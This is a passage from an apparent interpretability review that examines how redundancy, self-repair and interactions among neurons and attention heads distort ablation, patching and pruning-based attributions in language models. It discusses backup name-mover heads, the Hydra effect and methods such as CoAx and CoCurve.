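In Gemma 3 the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed grew about 20-fold. The Goodfire result also looks less sparse when it includes the one expert that is always active, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. inneratom-ai found that the model then keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, or 12% if all the active neurons are ranked together.

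These counts are consistent with the finding of six "an" neurons. Predicting the word after "an" takes grammar, topic and often facts from earlier in the text, and the six neurons supply only the preference for a word that starts with a vowel. A model could use hundreds of thousands of neurons on each word-piece even if each separate function depends on only a handful.

The counts may also be higher than necessary, because both studies rank neurons by how strongly they activate. Ranking them by contribution might preserve the same predictions with fewer neurons. Rerunning the 23 models with that ranking would show whether the number of neurons still grows with model size.

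## Factual answers that several different neuron sets can change

Cammarata's essay uses 18 neurons in Qwen3-32B as an example of a small group that matters to a factual answer. Removing them changed the model's answer to a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, from "Scar", the villain, to "Simba", the hero. Goodfire drew an attribution graph, which maps how units influence one another and the output on a single prompt, and picked out these neurons as related to the film. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, removing all 18 cut the probability of "Scar" to 0.24, while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91.

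The comparison is good evidence that the group matters, but it shows almost nothing about each neuron in it, because the two probabilities are consistent with several explanations. All 18 neurons could raise the log-odds of "Scar" by the same amount, with their effects adding up. Removing any one of them would then lower the probability only from 0.91 to 0.89, and a researcher who tested them one at a time might discard them all. Or one neuron could produce the whole effect while the other 17 do nothing. Some neurons could also replace others, as the "an" neurons do.

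The paper's author, Yavuz, adds that Goodfire's write-up doesn't explain how Goodfire chose the group's size or removed neurons. Eighteen neurons have 262,144 subsets. Yavuz used groups of twelve, which have 4,096, and measured every subset in models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. Because the neurons and models are different, the results can't confirm or refute Goodfire's demonstration, but they give an idea of what a group result can leave out.

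### Ten capitals and a nearly constant signal

In the first study, Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm", and measured the margin, which is the logit of the right letter minus the logit of the wrong one. For each question, Yavuz picked twelve neurons from layers 14 and 21. Six had the largest effects under zero ablation. The other six ranked highest among the remaining neurons by gradient times activation, which gave neurons with weak individual effects a chance of being included. Yavuz intervened only at the last token of the prompt.

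The twelve neurons passed the usual tests. Zeroing them caused the 27% drop in preference for the right answer mentioned earlier, while zeroing twelve random neurons had no effect. Adding up the neurons' individual effects predicted the effects of subsets almost perfectly (R² = 0.99), and no pair's combined effect differed noticeably from the sum of its two individual effects. Rewording the questions barely changed which subsets had the largest effects. Zeroing a group chosen on the first ten questions also lowered the preference for the right answer by 24% on ten new ones.

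Yet replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions shifted the margin by about 1% at most, so the neurons seem to hold no information about any particular capital. A typical activation was about 2.5 in size and differed from its average on the other questions by only 0.12, so zeroing changed an activation about 20 times as much as a swap did. If the effect is proportional to the size of the change, a swap should shift the margin by little more than 1%.

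A constant signal can't directly favor the right letter, because the right letter varies. One neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions, and still did when Yavuz swapped the two options. It presumably helps later layers use information about the answer from other components. A researcher with only the zero-ablation results could easily have concluded that these neurons store the model's knowledge of capitals.

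Something similar may have happened with "knowledge neurons", Dai and colleagues' 2022 name for MLP neurons that appeared to store facts. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applies their method, which scores neurons by integrated gradients, to 20 prompts with answers such as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". In the layer studied, which has 3,072 neurons, the same eight neurons each ranked in the top 20 on at least 16 of the prompts, whereas neurons that store separate facts should differ between prompts. Zeroing the top 20 even raised the probability of the right answer, by 8 percentage points on average. According to the paper, these neurons push the output towards function words, so removing them makes the factual answer more likely.

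### From "Scar" to "Simba" in three smaller models

Yavuz's second study used questions that take two steps. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz calls the intermediate name the bridge. The study used 20 of these two-step chains, which Yavuz wrote, including one from the Eiffel Tower through France to Paris. The three models answered almost every individual step correctly, but each got only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions right. The typical mistake was to give the bridge as the answer. Yavuz kept the chains on which a model got both steps right and answered the combined question correctly by a margin of at least 1.

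To change an answer, Yavuz ran the model on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"), saved the activations of twelve neurons, and patched them into the run on the full question. Yavuz chose the neurons separately for each chain, again using a mixture of measured and estimated effects. The margin now compares the scores of the first word-piece of the right answer and the first word-piece of the bridge, and the answer counts as flipped when the bridge scores higher.

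| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by patching the twelve neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Model's reply then begins with the bridge | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Flipped by patching twelve random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest flipping set: median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Flipped chains with two disjoint flipping sets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
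| Additive fit: R² | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Additive fit: slope | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

No chain needed all twelve neurons, and in 8 of the 28 flipped chains a single neuron was enough. On the Lion King question, the smallest sets had 4, 8 and 7 neurons in the three models. The effect grew smoothly as Yavuz patched more neurons, with no sudden jump when the last essential neuron was added. Testing only the full twelve would have shown a real effect, but not that four of them could produce it in Qwen3-1.7B.

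The effects of these neurons depend on the question much more than those of the capital neurons do. Patching the same neurons typically lowered the margin by 9% to 18% on other chains, compared with 152% to 189% on their own chain. The ranking of subsets carried over to rewordings of the same question.

Much of the patch's effect, however, is damage to the right answer that has little to do with the bridge. Activations taken from the full question of an unrelated chain lowered the margin by 85% to 92%, about half as much as activations from the matching first step. Since the models were already prone to stop at the bridge, "Simba" may be the answer they give when the second step fails. The same could be true of Qwen3-32B, and the change to "Simba" would then be weak evidence that the 18 neurons represent Scar in particular.

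### Why one patch can be enough when no single removal is

If patching one neuron flips an answer, it is tempting to conclude that the model relied on that neuron. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that this doesn't follow, even when the output is a plain linear readout. Suppose that input A should get a positive score and input B a negative one. The experimenter runs the network on B and either patches unit i with its activation from A or removes the unit. The score changes by

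- patching: wᵢ(aᵢ on A − aᵢ on B)
- ablation: −wᵢ(aᵢ on B)

The effect of patching a unit depends on how much its activation differs between the two inputs, and the effect of ablating it depends on its activation on B. Either effect can be large while the other is small.

Khemais gives a construction that works for two or more units. With three units, each has an outgoing weight of 1 and an activation of 1 on input A and −0.5 on input B. The constant b is 0.5, so the score on B is −1.

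| Change made on input B | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | B |
| Patch any one unit | 0.5 | A |
| Ablate any one unit | −0.5 | B |
| Ablate any two units | 0 | tie |
| Ablate all three units | 0.5 | A |

Patching any one of the units flips the answer, but no single unit is necessary for the original answer. The score has to rise by more than 1 to change the answer. Patching a unit raises it from −0.5 to 1, which is enough, while ablating it raises it only to 0.

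The gap would exist even if there were no other units, although Khemais attributes it to redundancy, because the remaining units and the constant still support the answer after one unit is gone. With a single unit that has the same weight and activations, and with b = −0.5, the score on B is again −1. Patching raises it to 0.5 and ablation raises it only to −0.5, because the patch is a bigger change. Redundancy can also produce the gap, as in the earlier "A or B" component. An experimenter who finds that a unit is sufficient under patching and unnecessary under ablation therefore can't yet conclude that it has a backup.

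The two formulas also explain why zeroing the capital neurons did damage but swapping their activations between questions did not. Those activations are high but almost the same for every question. Khemais's example shows the opposite pattern. Khemais found a case closer to that example in a small transformer trained on an artificial task. Patching one site moved the output past its value on the other input, but ablating the same site left most answers correct.

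Yavuz selected separate groups for patching and for zeroing on the two-hop questions, so those results don't compare the two interventions on the same neurons. The effects still differed as expected. Patching raised the bridge's logit by a median of 4.1 and lowered the right answer's by 3.7, while zeroing raised the bridge's by only 2.7 and lowered the right answer's by 5.4. A patch brings in activity that favours another answer, whereas zeroing mostly removes support for the right one. For instance, when asked for the home country of the *Mona Lisa*'s painter, Qwen3-1.7B began its reply with "Leonardo da Vinci" after patching and answered "France" after zeroing.

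### Disjoint sets and the size of the margin

In 17 of the 28 flipped chains, Yavuz found at least two flipping sets with no neurons in common. Two researchers could each find a different one of these sets, run the same tests and name entirely different neurons as the ones that change the answer.

The margin alone can determine whether two disjoint sets of neurons can each flip an answer. Suppose that patching any one of twelve neurons lowers the margin by 0.6 and that the effects add up. If the margin is 3, any six neurons flip the answer (6 × 0.6 = 3.6), and so do the other six. If the margin is 4, flipping the answer takes seven neurons (7 × 0.6 = 4.2), and any two sets of seven out of twelve overlap.

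Among the flipped chains, 13 of the 15 with a margin below 4 had disjoint flipping sets, compared with 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. A margin of 4 means that the model assigns the right answer about 55 times the probability of the bridge. Yavuz calls the link between confidence and disjoint sets exploratory, because the cut-off of 4 was chosen after the Qwen3-1.7B results were examined, and the chains with small margins also differ from the others in subject and model. Even if the link holds up, it needn't mean that models store high-confidence facts in fewer places, because a larger margin takes more neurons to overcome, which leaves fewer for a second set.

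The effects on these questions were roughly additive, but with slopes of about 0.8, meaning that a subset's effect was typically about a fifth smaller than the sum of its members' individual effects. This shortfall was hard to see in pairs. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs departed from additivity by more than Yavuz's threshold, which was at least 5% of the full group's effect. But twelve neurons form 66 pairs, so if the full group falls a fifth short of the sum and the shortfall is spread evenly over the pairs, each pair accounts for only about 0.4% of the full effect. Many interactions too small to detect individually can therefore add up to a visible shortfall.

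The disjoint sets are further evidence of this shortfall. If effects were exactly additive and every neuron moved the margin in the same direction, two disjoint flipping sets would together lower the margin by more than 200%, and the full group would lower it by at least as much. On the seven chains that all three models could answer, the full group's median effect in Gemma was 180%, so the effect exceeded 200% on at most three chains. But five of the seven had disjoint flipping sets, so in at least two chains either the neurons' effects overlapped or some of the twelve neurons moved the margin in the opposite direction from the rest.

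The sets warrant caution for two reasons. Yavuz identified the disjoint sets by the margin and didn't check that the model would write the bridge after each patch. Yavuz did check four small sets this way, on the Lion King question in Qwen3-1.7B. All four produced "Simba", but they shared the same two neurons. The choice of candidates also favours neurons that matter individually, so a group of perfect substitutes would probably not have been among the twelve.

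### Several ways to the wrong answer, several ways to the right one

Earlier work defined separate sets differently. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes "degenerate knowledge neurons", distinct sets of neurons that store the same fact. At least one of the sets must be active for the model to get the fact right. Each set may also store facts that the others don't, so the sets need not be interchangeable in general. A follow-up, *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024), extends the idea from pairs of neurons to larger subsets that can each express the fact independently, and accounts for the connections between neurons.

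If two sets are substitutes in this sense, disabling one leaves the right answer in place. Patching either of Yavuz's disjoint sets changes the answer. The sets are alternative ways to produce "Simba", and they don't imply that the model has two copies of the knowledge that leads to "Scar". The work on degenerate neurons is closer to evidence of spare copies, but it starts from knowledge neurons, and the results in *Darkness Visible* give reason to doubt that such neurons always store the facts credited to them.

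Shone and Dunlap, who had to change many neurons to make a model get most facts wrong, also found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are distributed over many neurons but still readable. This is more encouraging than the capital neurons would suggest, because if the relevant neurons have recognisable roles, researchers can use those roles to decide which groups to remove together instead of searching through all possible groups. Cammarata similarly estimates, from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90% of neurons' positive or negative sides have one main role. The answer may still not depend on a neuron with a readable role, so the joint test remains necessary.

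Yavuz's flipping sets contain only one to eight neurons, which seems to conflict with the need to change many, but differences between the tests could explain this. Yavuz used small models and questions on which the bridge was already a strong competitor, and patched in activations from a run in which the bridge was the right answer. Switching neurons off doesn't promote a particular wrong answer in this way. It has to weaken the right answer until another overtakes it, which should take more neurons when the model knows the fact well.

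A fact would also be hard to remove if several mechanisms each added support for it. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as one asking which country the Colosseum is in, and found several independent mechanisms whose contributions to the right answer add together. As with the "an" neurons, removing one mechanism may not change the answer, even if nothing compensates for the loss.

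Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested more directly whether a model can reach a right answer in several ways. They studied whole layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". They first looked for the earliest layer after which the name needs no further processing. To test a layer, they copied the name's representation from that layer into all later ones and checked whether the answer stayed the same. In their example, layer 9 was the earliest that passed.

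Next they tried to skip layers, filling the skipped ones with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". If the model then answered "English", they had skipped too many layers. A jump from the input to layer 5 failed, but a jump to layer 4 worked, and the next jump reached layer 8. Repeating this gave a short list of layers that could produce "German" while the skipped layers carried information about Gates.

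Most of the facts had at least one other sufficient set of layers when the route was allowed to end later than the original stopping point. These alternative routes were longer and reached deeper into the model. They are stronger evidence of redundancy than disjoint flipping sets, because each route produces the right answer instead of disrupting it. They don't identify redundant neurons, since a layer contains thousands of neurons and two routes may have layers in common. The alternative routes appeared under intervention, so the model may make little use of them in a normal run.

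Hochman and colleagues think these routes could explain why the best places to edit a fact often differ from the places where standard methods locate it, as Hase and colleagues reported in 2023. If a fact has to pass through several necessary steps, an edit can succeed at any of them, including steps that only transform what an earlier layer retrieved.

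## Attention heads that take over when others are removed

The neurons in the earlier cases may have worked in parallel, so that removing one left the others contributing as before. Attention heads are the best-studied example of components that change their behaviour after an ablation. At each word position, an attention head gives a weight to that position and to every earlier one, depending on their contents. It then copies information from the heavily weighted positions into the residual stream at the current position.

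### Name movers and their backups

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on the task that Chen and colleagues later used. For example, a prompt says that Mary and John go to the store and John gives someone a drink, and the model has to name that person. The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The right name's logit exceeded the repeated name's by 3.56 on average, and it was higher on 99.3% of prompts.

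In their account, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, and others use this to steer the late heads away from "John". Three late heads, the name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number gives the layer), then attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang's group called these negative name movers and speculated that they stop the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

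To check that they had found all the name movers, the researchers ablated the three together, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences about three unrelated people. The margin fell by only 5%. Other heads now had a strong direct effect on the output, and they called the eight strongest of these "backup name movers". Four of the eight had behaved much like name movers before the ablation.

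The result led Wang and colleagues to a stricter test of an explanation, which they call completeness. It requires the heads in the explanation to respond as the whole model does when the same subset is knocked out of both. Their 26 heads, which included the backups, passed when the researchers chose subsets at random or by type of head. But when they searched for the worst subsets, they found some for which the explanation's margin differed from the whole model's by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin.

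### The Hydra effect

Wang's group suspected that the backups came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely on any of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. Compensation can therefore arise without dropout, though dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

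One study compared two measures on 1,209 factual prompts. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and all later layers respond to the change. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

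In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. McGrath's group called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted that answer was ablated. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

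The paper uses two toy models to distinguish these responses. Let the output be y = x + f, where x is the component to be ablated and u is its normal value.

- Erasure: f = −x
- Self-repair: f = 0 while x = u, and f = u otherwise

Setting x to zero leaves y unchanged in both models. Under erasure, f was already cancelling x, whereas under self-repair f was inactive until x was removed.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next word and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. Ablating many of the heads in later layers led to some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

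Possibly 30% of the self-repair came from the model's final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the remaining contributions are divided by a smaller number and end up larger. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear explanation.

### What joint ablation adds

In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (July 2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues measured the effects of removing the name movers and their backups, individually and jointly. They removed heads by setting their outputs to zero and used a single sentence template, on which the margin was 2.57 with all heads intact.

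| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 2.29 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 2.27 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.27 |

Removing the backups lowers the margin by 0.30 while the name movers are in place, and by 1.30 − 0.28 = 1.02 once the name movers are gone. The margin is a difference between logits, and apart from the final normalisation, the components' contributions to it add up. If the other components had kept contributing the same amounts, the effects of the removals would have added up too. This differs from the case of the "an" neurons, where the shape of the KL divergence could have produced a similar gap even if no neuron changed its contribution.

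The direct contributions to the margin show where the change took place.

| Heads | Intact model | After removing the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The documented backups' contribution rose by 1.11 and that of the other 133 heads by 1.17, so the backups account for slightly less than half of the heads' response. In the intact model, the eleven name movers and backups directly contribute 3.09, which is more than the whole margin. Removing all eleven lowered the margin by only 1.30, so much of the compensation comes from outside the group. If nothing else had responded to their removal, the model would have preferred the wrong name.

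### Rescoring the heads after a removal

Gong and colleagues turned this into a search method called CoAx. Single ablation of the intact model gives a backup a low score because the backup does little while the name movers are present. CoAx looks for heads whose effect grows after their removal:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate head alone and record how the logits change.
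3. Ablate the known heads (here the three name movers) together. The resulting logits are the new reference.
4. With the known heads still removed, ablate each candidate in turn and record the change from the new reference.
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4, and rank the candidates by the difference.

The size of a change is its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. Shifting every logit by the same amount therefore counts as no change, since it doesn't affect the probabilities. A head that matters equally before and after the removal scores zero. With 141 candidates, the method needs 283 ablated runs over the prompts. It measures how each candidate interacts with the removed heads as a group, without testing each combination.

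CoAx's ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best gradient-based score from the intact model and 75.8% for step 4 alone, without subtracting the original effect. But only four of the eight heads labeled as backups in 2022 were in CoAx's top eight, and about six were in its top twenty.

Those labels favour any method that begins by removing the name movers, because Wang's group chose the backups by their effect after the same removal. Gong's group therefore built another reference set of five intact heads that attend to the right name and could copy it, but contribute little. Three were documented backups and two were new. CoAx ranked these five above other heads 98.3% of the time.

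CoAx needs a list of the heads to remove first, but not the right answers or any backup labels. Gong's group tried 16 other sets of three heads at similar depths whose removal did similar damage, and the figure dropped to about 40%, worse than guessing. Adding four unrelated heads to the name movers reduced it to 74%. Supplying only one of the three name movers still gave 94%, but an incomplete list could fail elsewhere. With the three substitutes in the toy network, for example, removing just one would leave the other two able to replace each other, so both would score zero.

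Once a researcher has the list, simpler methods may also work. One method ranks heads by how closely the strength of their output follows that of the name movers. It requires no ablation and gave 93%.

Gong's group tested whether the selected heads compensate by removing the name movers while holding a chosen set of other heads at their outputs from the intact run, so that those heads could not respond. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57 when they held the eight documented backups, 0.90 when they held CoAx's top eight, and 0.27 when they held random heads. These tests are stronger evidence than the ranking is that the heads' responses protect the answer.

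There is less evidence beyond this group of heads because backup heads have not been documented in any other model. Twelve further tests on GPT-2 small covered four types of head. The scores agreed with the results of freezing individual heads in eleven of them, but the average rank correlation across all twelve was only 0.12.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) that self-repair does have a single explanation. In their view, some components already push against the ablated one in the intact model, and ablation reduces that opposition by an amount that depends on how far it moves the activation, without any spare component switching on.

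They measure this distance with pairs of prompts that call for opposite answers, such as a true statement and a false version of it. Let m be the midpoint between a unit's activations on the two prompts. Let Δ be its activation on the other prompt minus its activation on the present one. Replacing the activation with a value v is then a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 gives the unit its value on the other prompt. Suppose a unit's activation is 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one. Setting it to the average, 5, is a dose of 0. Setting it to zero on the true statement is a dose of −5, because zero is five times as far from the average as the unit's value on the false statement, and in the same direction. On the false statement, setting it to zero is a dose of +5, which exaggerates the unit's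 signal instead of removing it.

Experimenters who use zero, mean or resampling ablation therefore don't control the dose. Even mean ablation, which averages near 0, took head 9.6 outside the range −1 to +1 on 40% of prompt pairs, and head 9.9 on 8%. Uneven doses could explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda found, although Ahmad and colleagues didn't repeat that experiment.

Within this range, they describe the contribution of a later unit to the answer with a straight line:

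E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the unit's contribution at a dose of 0, and γ is how strongly it responds to the ablated component. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on. One neuron in Google's Gemma-2-9B has own = −0.33 and γ = −0.73 on true statements. In the intact model it contributes −1.06, which works against the right answer. Its contribution is −0.33 at a dose of 0 and about +0.40 at −1. A researcher who saw the contribution rise by 0.73 after an ablation might call the neuron a backup, but at a dose of 0 it still works against the right answer, only less strongly.

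### Testing for counterweights

Ahmad's group tested this on true and false statements in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the answer. The group varied the strength of its intervention on these neurons and measured 81 later units, chosen because their output vectors promote or suppress truth-related words. Of these, 68 responded measurably, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. The proportions may differ for units not selected by vocabulary.

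To check whether units switched on abruptly, the group fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict the contributions at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model. The straight line is an approximation, since a gentle curve fitted better and the responses levelled off outside the tested range. Still, a unit that stayed idle until the signal fell below some threshold would have responded quite differently. The slopes also tended to be steeper for units whose incoming weights were more closely aligned with the output of the altered neurons, which suggests that training had built in the connection.

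They then applied the method to heads 9.6 and 9.9 in GPT-2 small. Of ten published heads in later layers, seven followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7, one of the negative name movers, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. McDougall and colleagues had earlier found that this head suppresses whatever word the model is about to predict, so a weaker prediction leaves it less to suppress. The slopes of the seven heads that Ahmad's group list as backups added up to only −0.32, and two of those heads had no measurable response.

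### How much of self-repair survives

The dose results make it less likely that backup heads are idle until needed. Gong and colleagues found something similar when they weakened the name movers in steps of 25%. The damage from removing a backup rose almost evenly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The group calls this graded recruitment, but a linear response would produce the same pattern. The backups were also active before any weakening, together adding 0.57 to the margin.

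Head 10.7 also helps explain why the heads outside the documented group responded so strongly. The eight heads that Gong's group picked for the largest rise in direct contribution repeatedly included 10.7. Preventing those eight from responding caused a drop of 1.62, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups. Holding 10.7 alone at its intact output would measure its share of that drop.

Relieved opposition alone, though, cannot explain why the performance drop from removing the backups grows from 0.30 to 1.02 when the name movers are also removed. A head that always subtracts a fixed share of the signal would reduce that drop by the same proportion whether or not the name movers were present. The backups themselves must therefore contribute more once the name movers are gone.

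Ahmad's group call these heads counterweights because their slopes are negative, but a head can have a negative slope and still favour the right answer throughout, as the documented backups do when taken together. "Release of opposition" is a poor description of a head that already helps and helps more as the others weaken. The two papers differ more in what they call such heads than in how they describe their behaviour. Ahmad's group also acknowledge that their results don't rule out components that switch on only after an ablation.

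Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much each source contributed to the repair on the same task in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. After they removed the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name, the rest of the network restored 0.97 of the lost margin. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 and increased contributions from other components for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for the final normalisation. Roughly half of the repair therefore still looks like backup. The true share could be lower, because the 0.51 covers every component outside the removed heads and the known suppressors, and some of these may be unidentified counterweights.

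Components often oppose each other even when none has been ablated. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's output during normal operation in five of seven model families. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. This finding makes counterweights more plausible in general, but it doesn't support their existence in GPT-2, which was one of the two families without the pattern.

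Self-repair may also matter less in larger models. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order, after removing heads that directly contributed 0.5 to the margin. The model with 410 million parameters made up the whole loss and slightly more, while the margin of the 12-billion-parameter model still fell by about 0.38. Before ablation, suppression was about 25% of the margin in the smaller model and 5% in the larger, so ablation had less suppression to reduce in the larger model. Other attention heads also responded less. On this task, a single ablation would therefore hide much more of a head's contribution in the smaller model than in the larger one.

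## Pruning: importance scores that redundancy distorts

Pruning means deleting parts of a trained network to reduce its size and the compute it needs. Researchers usually score every unit, delete the lowest-scoring ones and check how well the network still works. If the scores are right, these deletions should do little harm, so pruning is also a practical test of attribution. The test is demanding because pruning removes many units at once, using scores that describe them one at a time. For example, a backup head looks dispensable under single ablation, so pruning by that score will delete it.

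### Adding up single scores

Mozer and Smolensky scored whole units, whereas Optimal Brain Damage, which LeCun and colleagues published in 1990, scores individual weights. As *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020) explains, the method approximates the loss by a quadratic function, assumes that training has finished (so the slope of the loss is zero), and ignores interactions between weights. In this approximation, each weight affects the loss separately. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that without such interactions, the best k units to delete are the k with the lowest scores.

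Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, write out what this leaves out. If S is the set of deleted units in a layer, the squared error in the layer's output is

error(S) = Σ Qᵢᵢ + Σ Qᵢⱼ, where Qᵢⱼ = (wᵢ · wⱼ) × E[yᵢ · yⱼ]

Here wᵢ is the vector of unit i's outgoing weights, yᵢ lists its activations over a text, and E is the average over texts. The first sum adds up the errors from deleting each unit in S on its own. The second sum, over pairs of different units in S, is positive when the units tend to push the output in the same direction and negative when their errors partly cancel. Most pruning methods drop the second sum.

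That sum can be large even in a purely linear layer, because the error is squared. In the 45-unit network, each of the forty lightly weighted units contributed 0.05. Removing one gives a squared error of 0.0025, and forty of these add up to 0.1. Removing all forty together gives a squared error of 2² = 4, which is 40 times as much. This happens because the small errors all have the same sign, not because the units compensate for one another.

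*CoCurve* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author also led the work on CoAx, applies a similar split to attention heads and groups of MLP neurons across a whole model. The researchers removed each of 768 units in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct once and recorded how the next-word logits changed. They then estimated each pair's interaction from how closely the two changes lined up, instead of testing all 294,528 pairs directly. In this model, 87 units had low individual scores but strong interactions. Across five models, removing units of this kind did more damage than removing equally low-scoring units with weak interactions in 19 of 20 comparisons, by up to 23.7 percentage points.

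Two sets of units can therefore have the same single-unit scores but very different joint effects. CoCurve finds units whose removal causes small errors in the same direction, but it would miss the three substitutes in the toy network, which completely hide one another's effects. It infers interactions from single ablations, so a unit whose removal changes nothing gets an interaction of zero with every other unit.

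A common check on a score is to remove a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group and compare the damage. *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (2026) reports that, in a small digit classifier, removing high-scoring groups lowered accuracy by an average of 0.719 points more than removing low-scoring ones. A score can pass this test and still be of little use for pruning. Comparison with random deletion is a harder test. When Gong's group deleted 20% of Mistral-Small-24B at random, its average accuracy on twelve tasks fell from 66.7% to 57.7%. Four of the six established scoring methods they tried did worse, at 55.5% to 57.0%, while CoCurve kept 60.6%. The four may have done worse partly because they ignore interactions. Scores from different layers may also not be comparable, in which case a method could remove too much from one layer. On the smaller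 Llama model, all six methods beat random deletion at the same level of pruning.

Many pruning studies retrain the network after deleting units, which changes what the test measures. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) cites earlier work in which retraining overturned the ranking of attribution methods. *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (2026) removed 2,720 channels from image classifiers one at a time, without retraining, and also tried rebuilding a removed channel from eight others in its layer. Where the removal had done noticeable damage, rebuilding the channel reversed a median of 68.7% of it. The other channels held much of the missing information, but it reached the later layers only after the researchers rebuilt the channel.

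### Transformers that sort and reverse lists

Ye tested a gradient score on small transformers, each with 20 components (16 attention heads and four MLP blocks). Ye trained ten models that sort lists of numbers and nine usable models that reverse them, each from a different random starting point, or seed. The training lists had three to seven numbers, and the test lists had eight to eleven. An answer counted as right only if every number was correct.

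The score is the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to a component's weights. It measures how sharply the loss responds to small changes in those weights, so it differs from gradient times activation. Ye compared its ranking with the drop in accuracy after mean ablation of each component. The rank correlation averaged 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting, where it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 across seeds. Depth may partly explain the low correlation for sorting. Gradients in the sorting models were more than three times as large in the second layer as in the last, so a ranking that pools all layers favours early components whatever they do.

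Ye calls a component a "Gradient Bloat" if its gradient rank is at least six places higher than its single-ablation rank, and a "Hidden Hero" if it is at least six places lower. The table gives the average accuracy loss, in percentage points, after Ye removed components of each kind, with the spread across seeds.

| Components removed | Reversal | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Heroes | 36.4 ± 22.8 | 13.9 ± 9.4 |
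| Gradient Bloats | 10.1 ± 10.4 | 25.4 ± 23.2 |

On reversal, removing the components that the gradient underrated did the most damage, so pruning by gradient would tend to delete them too early. The damage is partly due to how these components, called Heroes, were selected, because a component counts as a Hero only if removing it alone does more damage than its gradient suggests.

The sorting result counts against single ablation more than against the gradient. Removing the Bloats together did more damage than removing the Heroes, although each Bloat had seemed unimportant by itself. Ye describes the gradient as overvaluing the Bloats, but pruning by gradient would have kept these components, which pruning by single ablation would have deleted.

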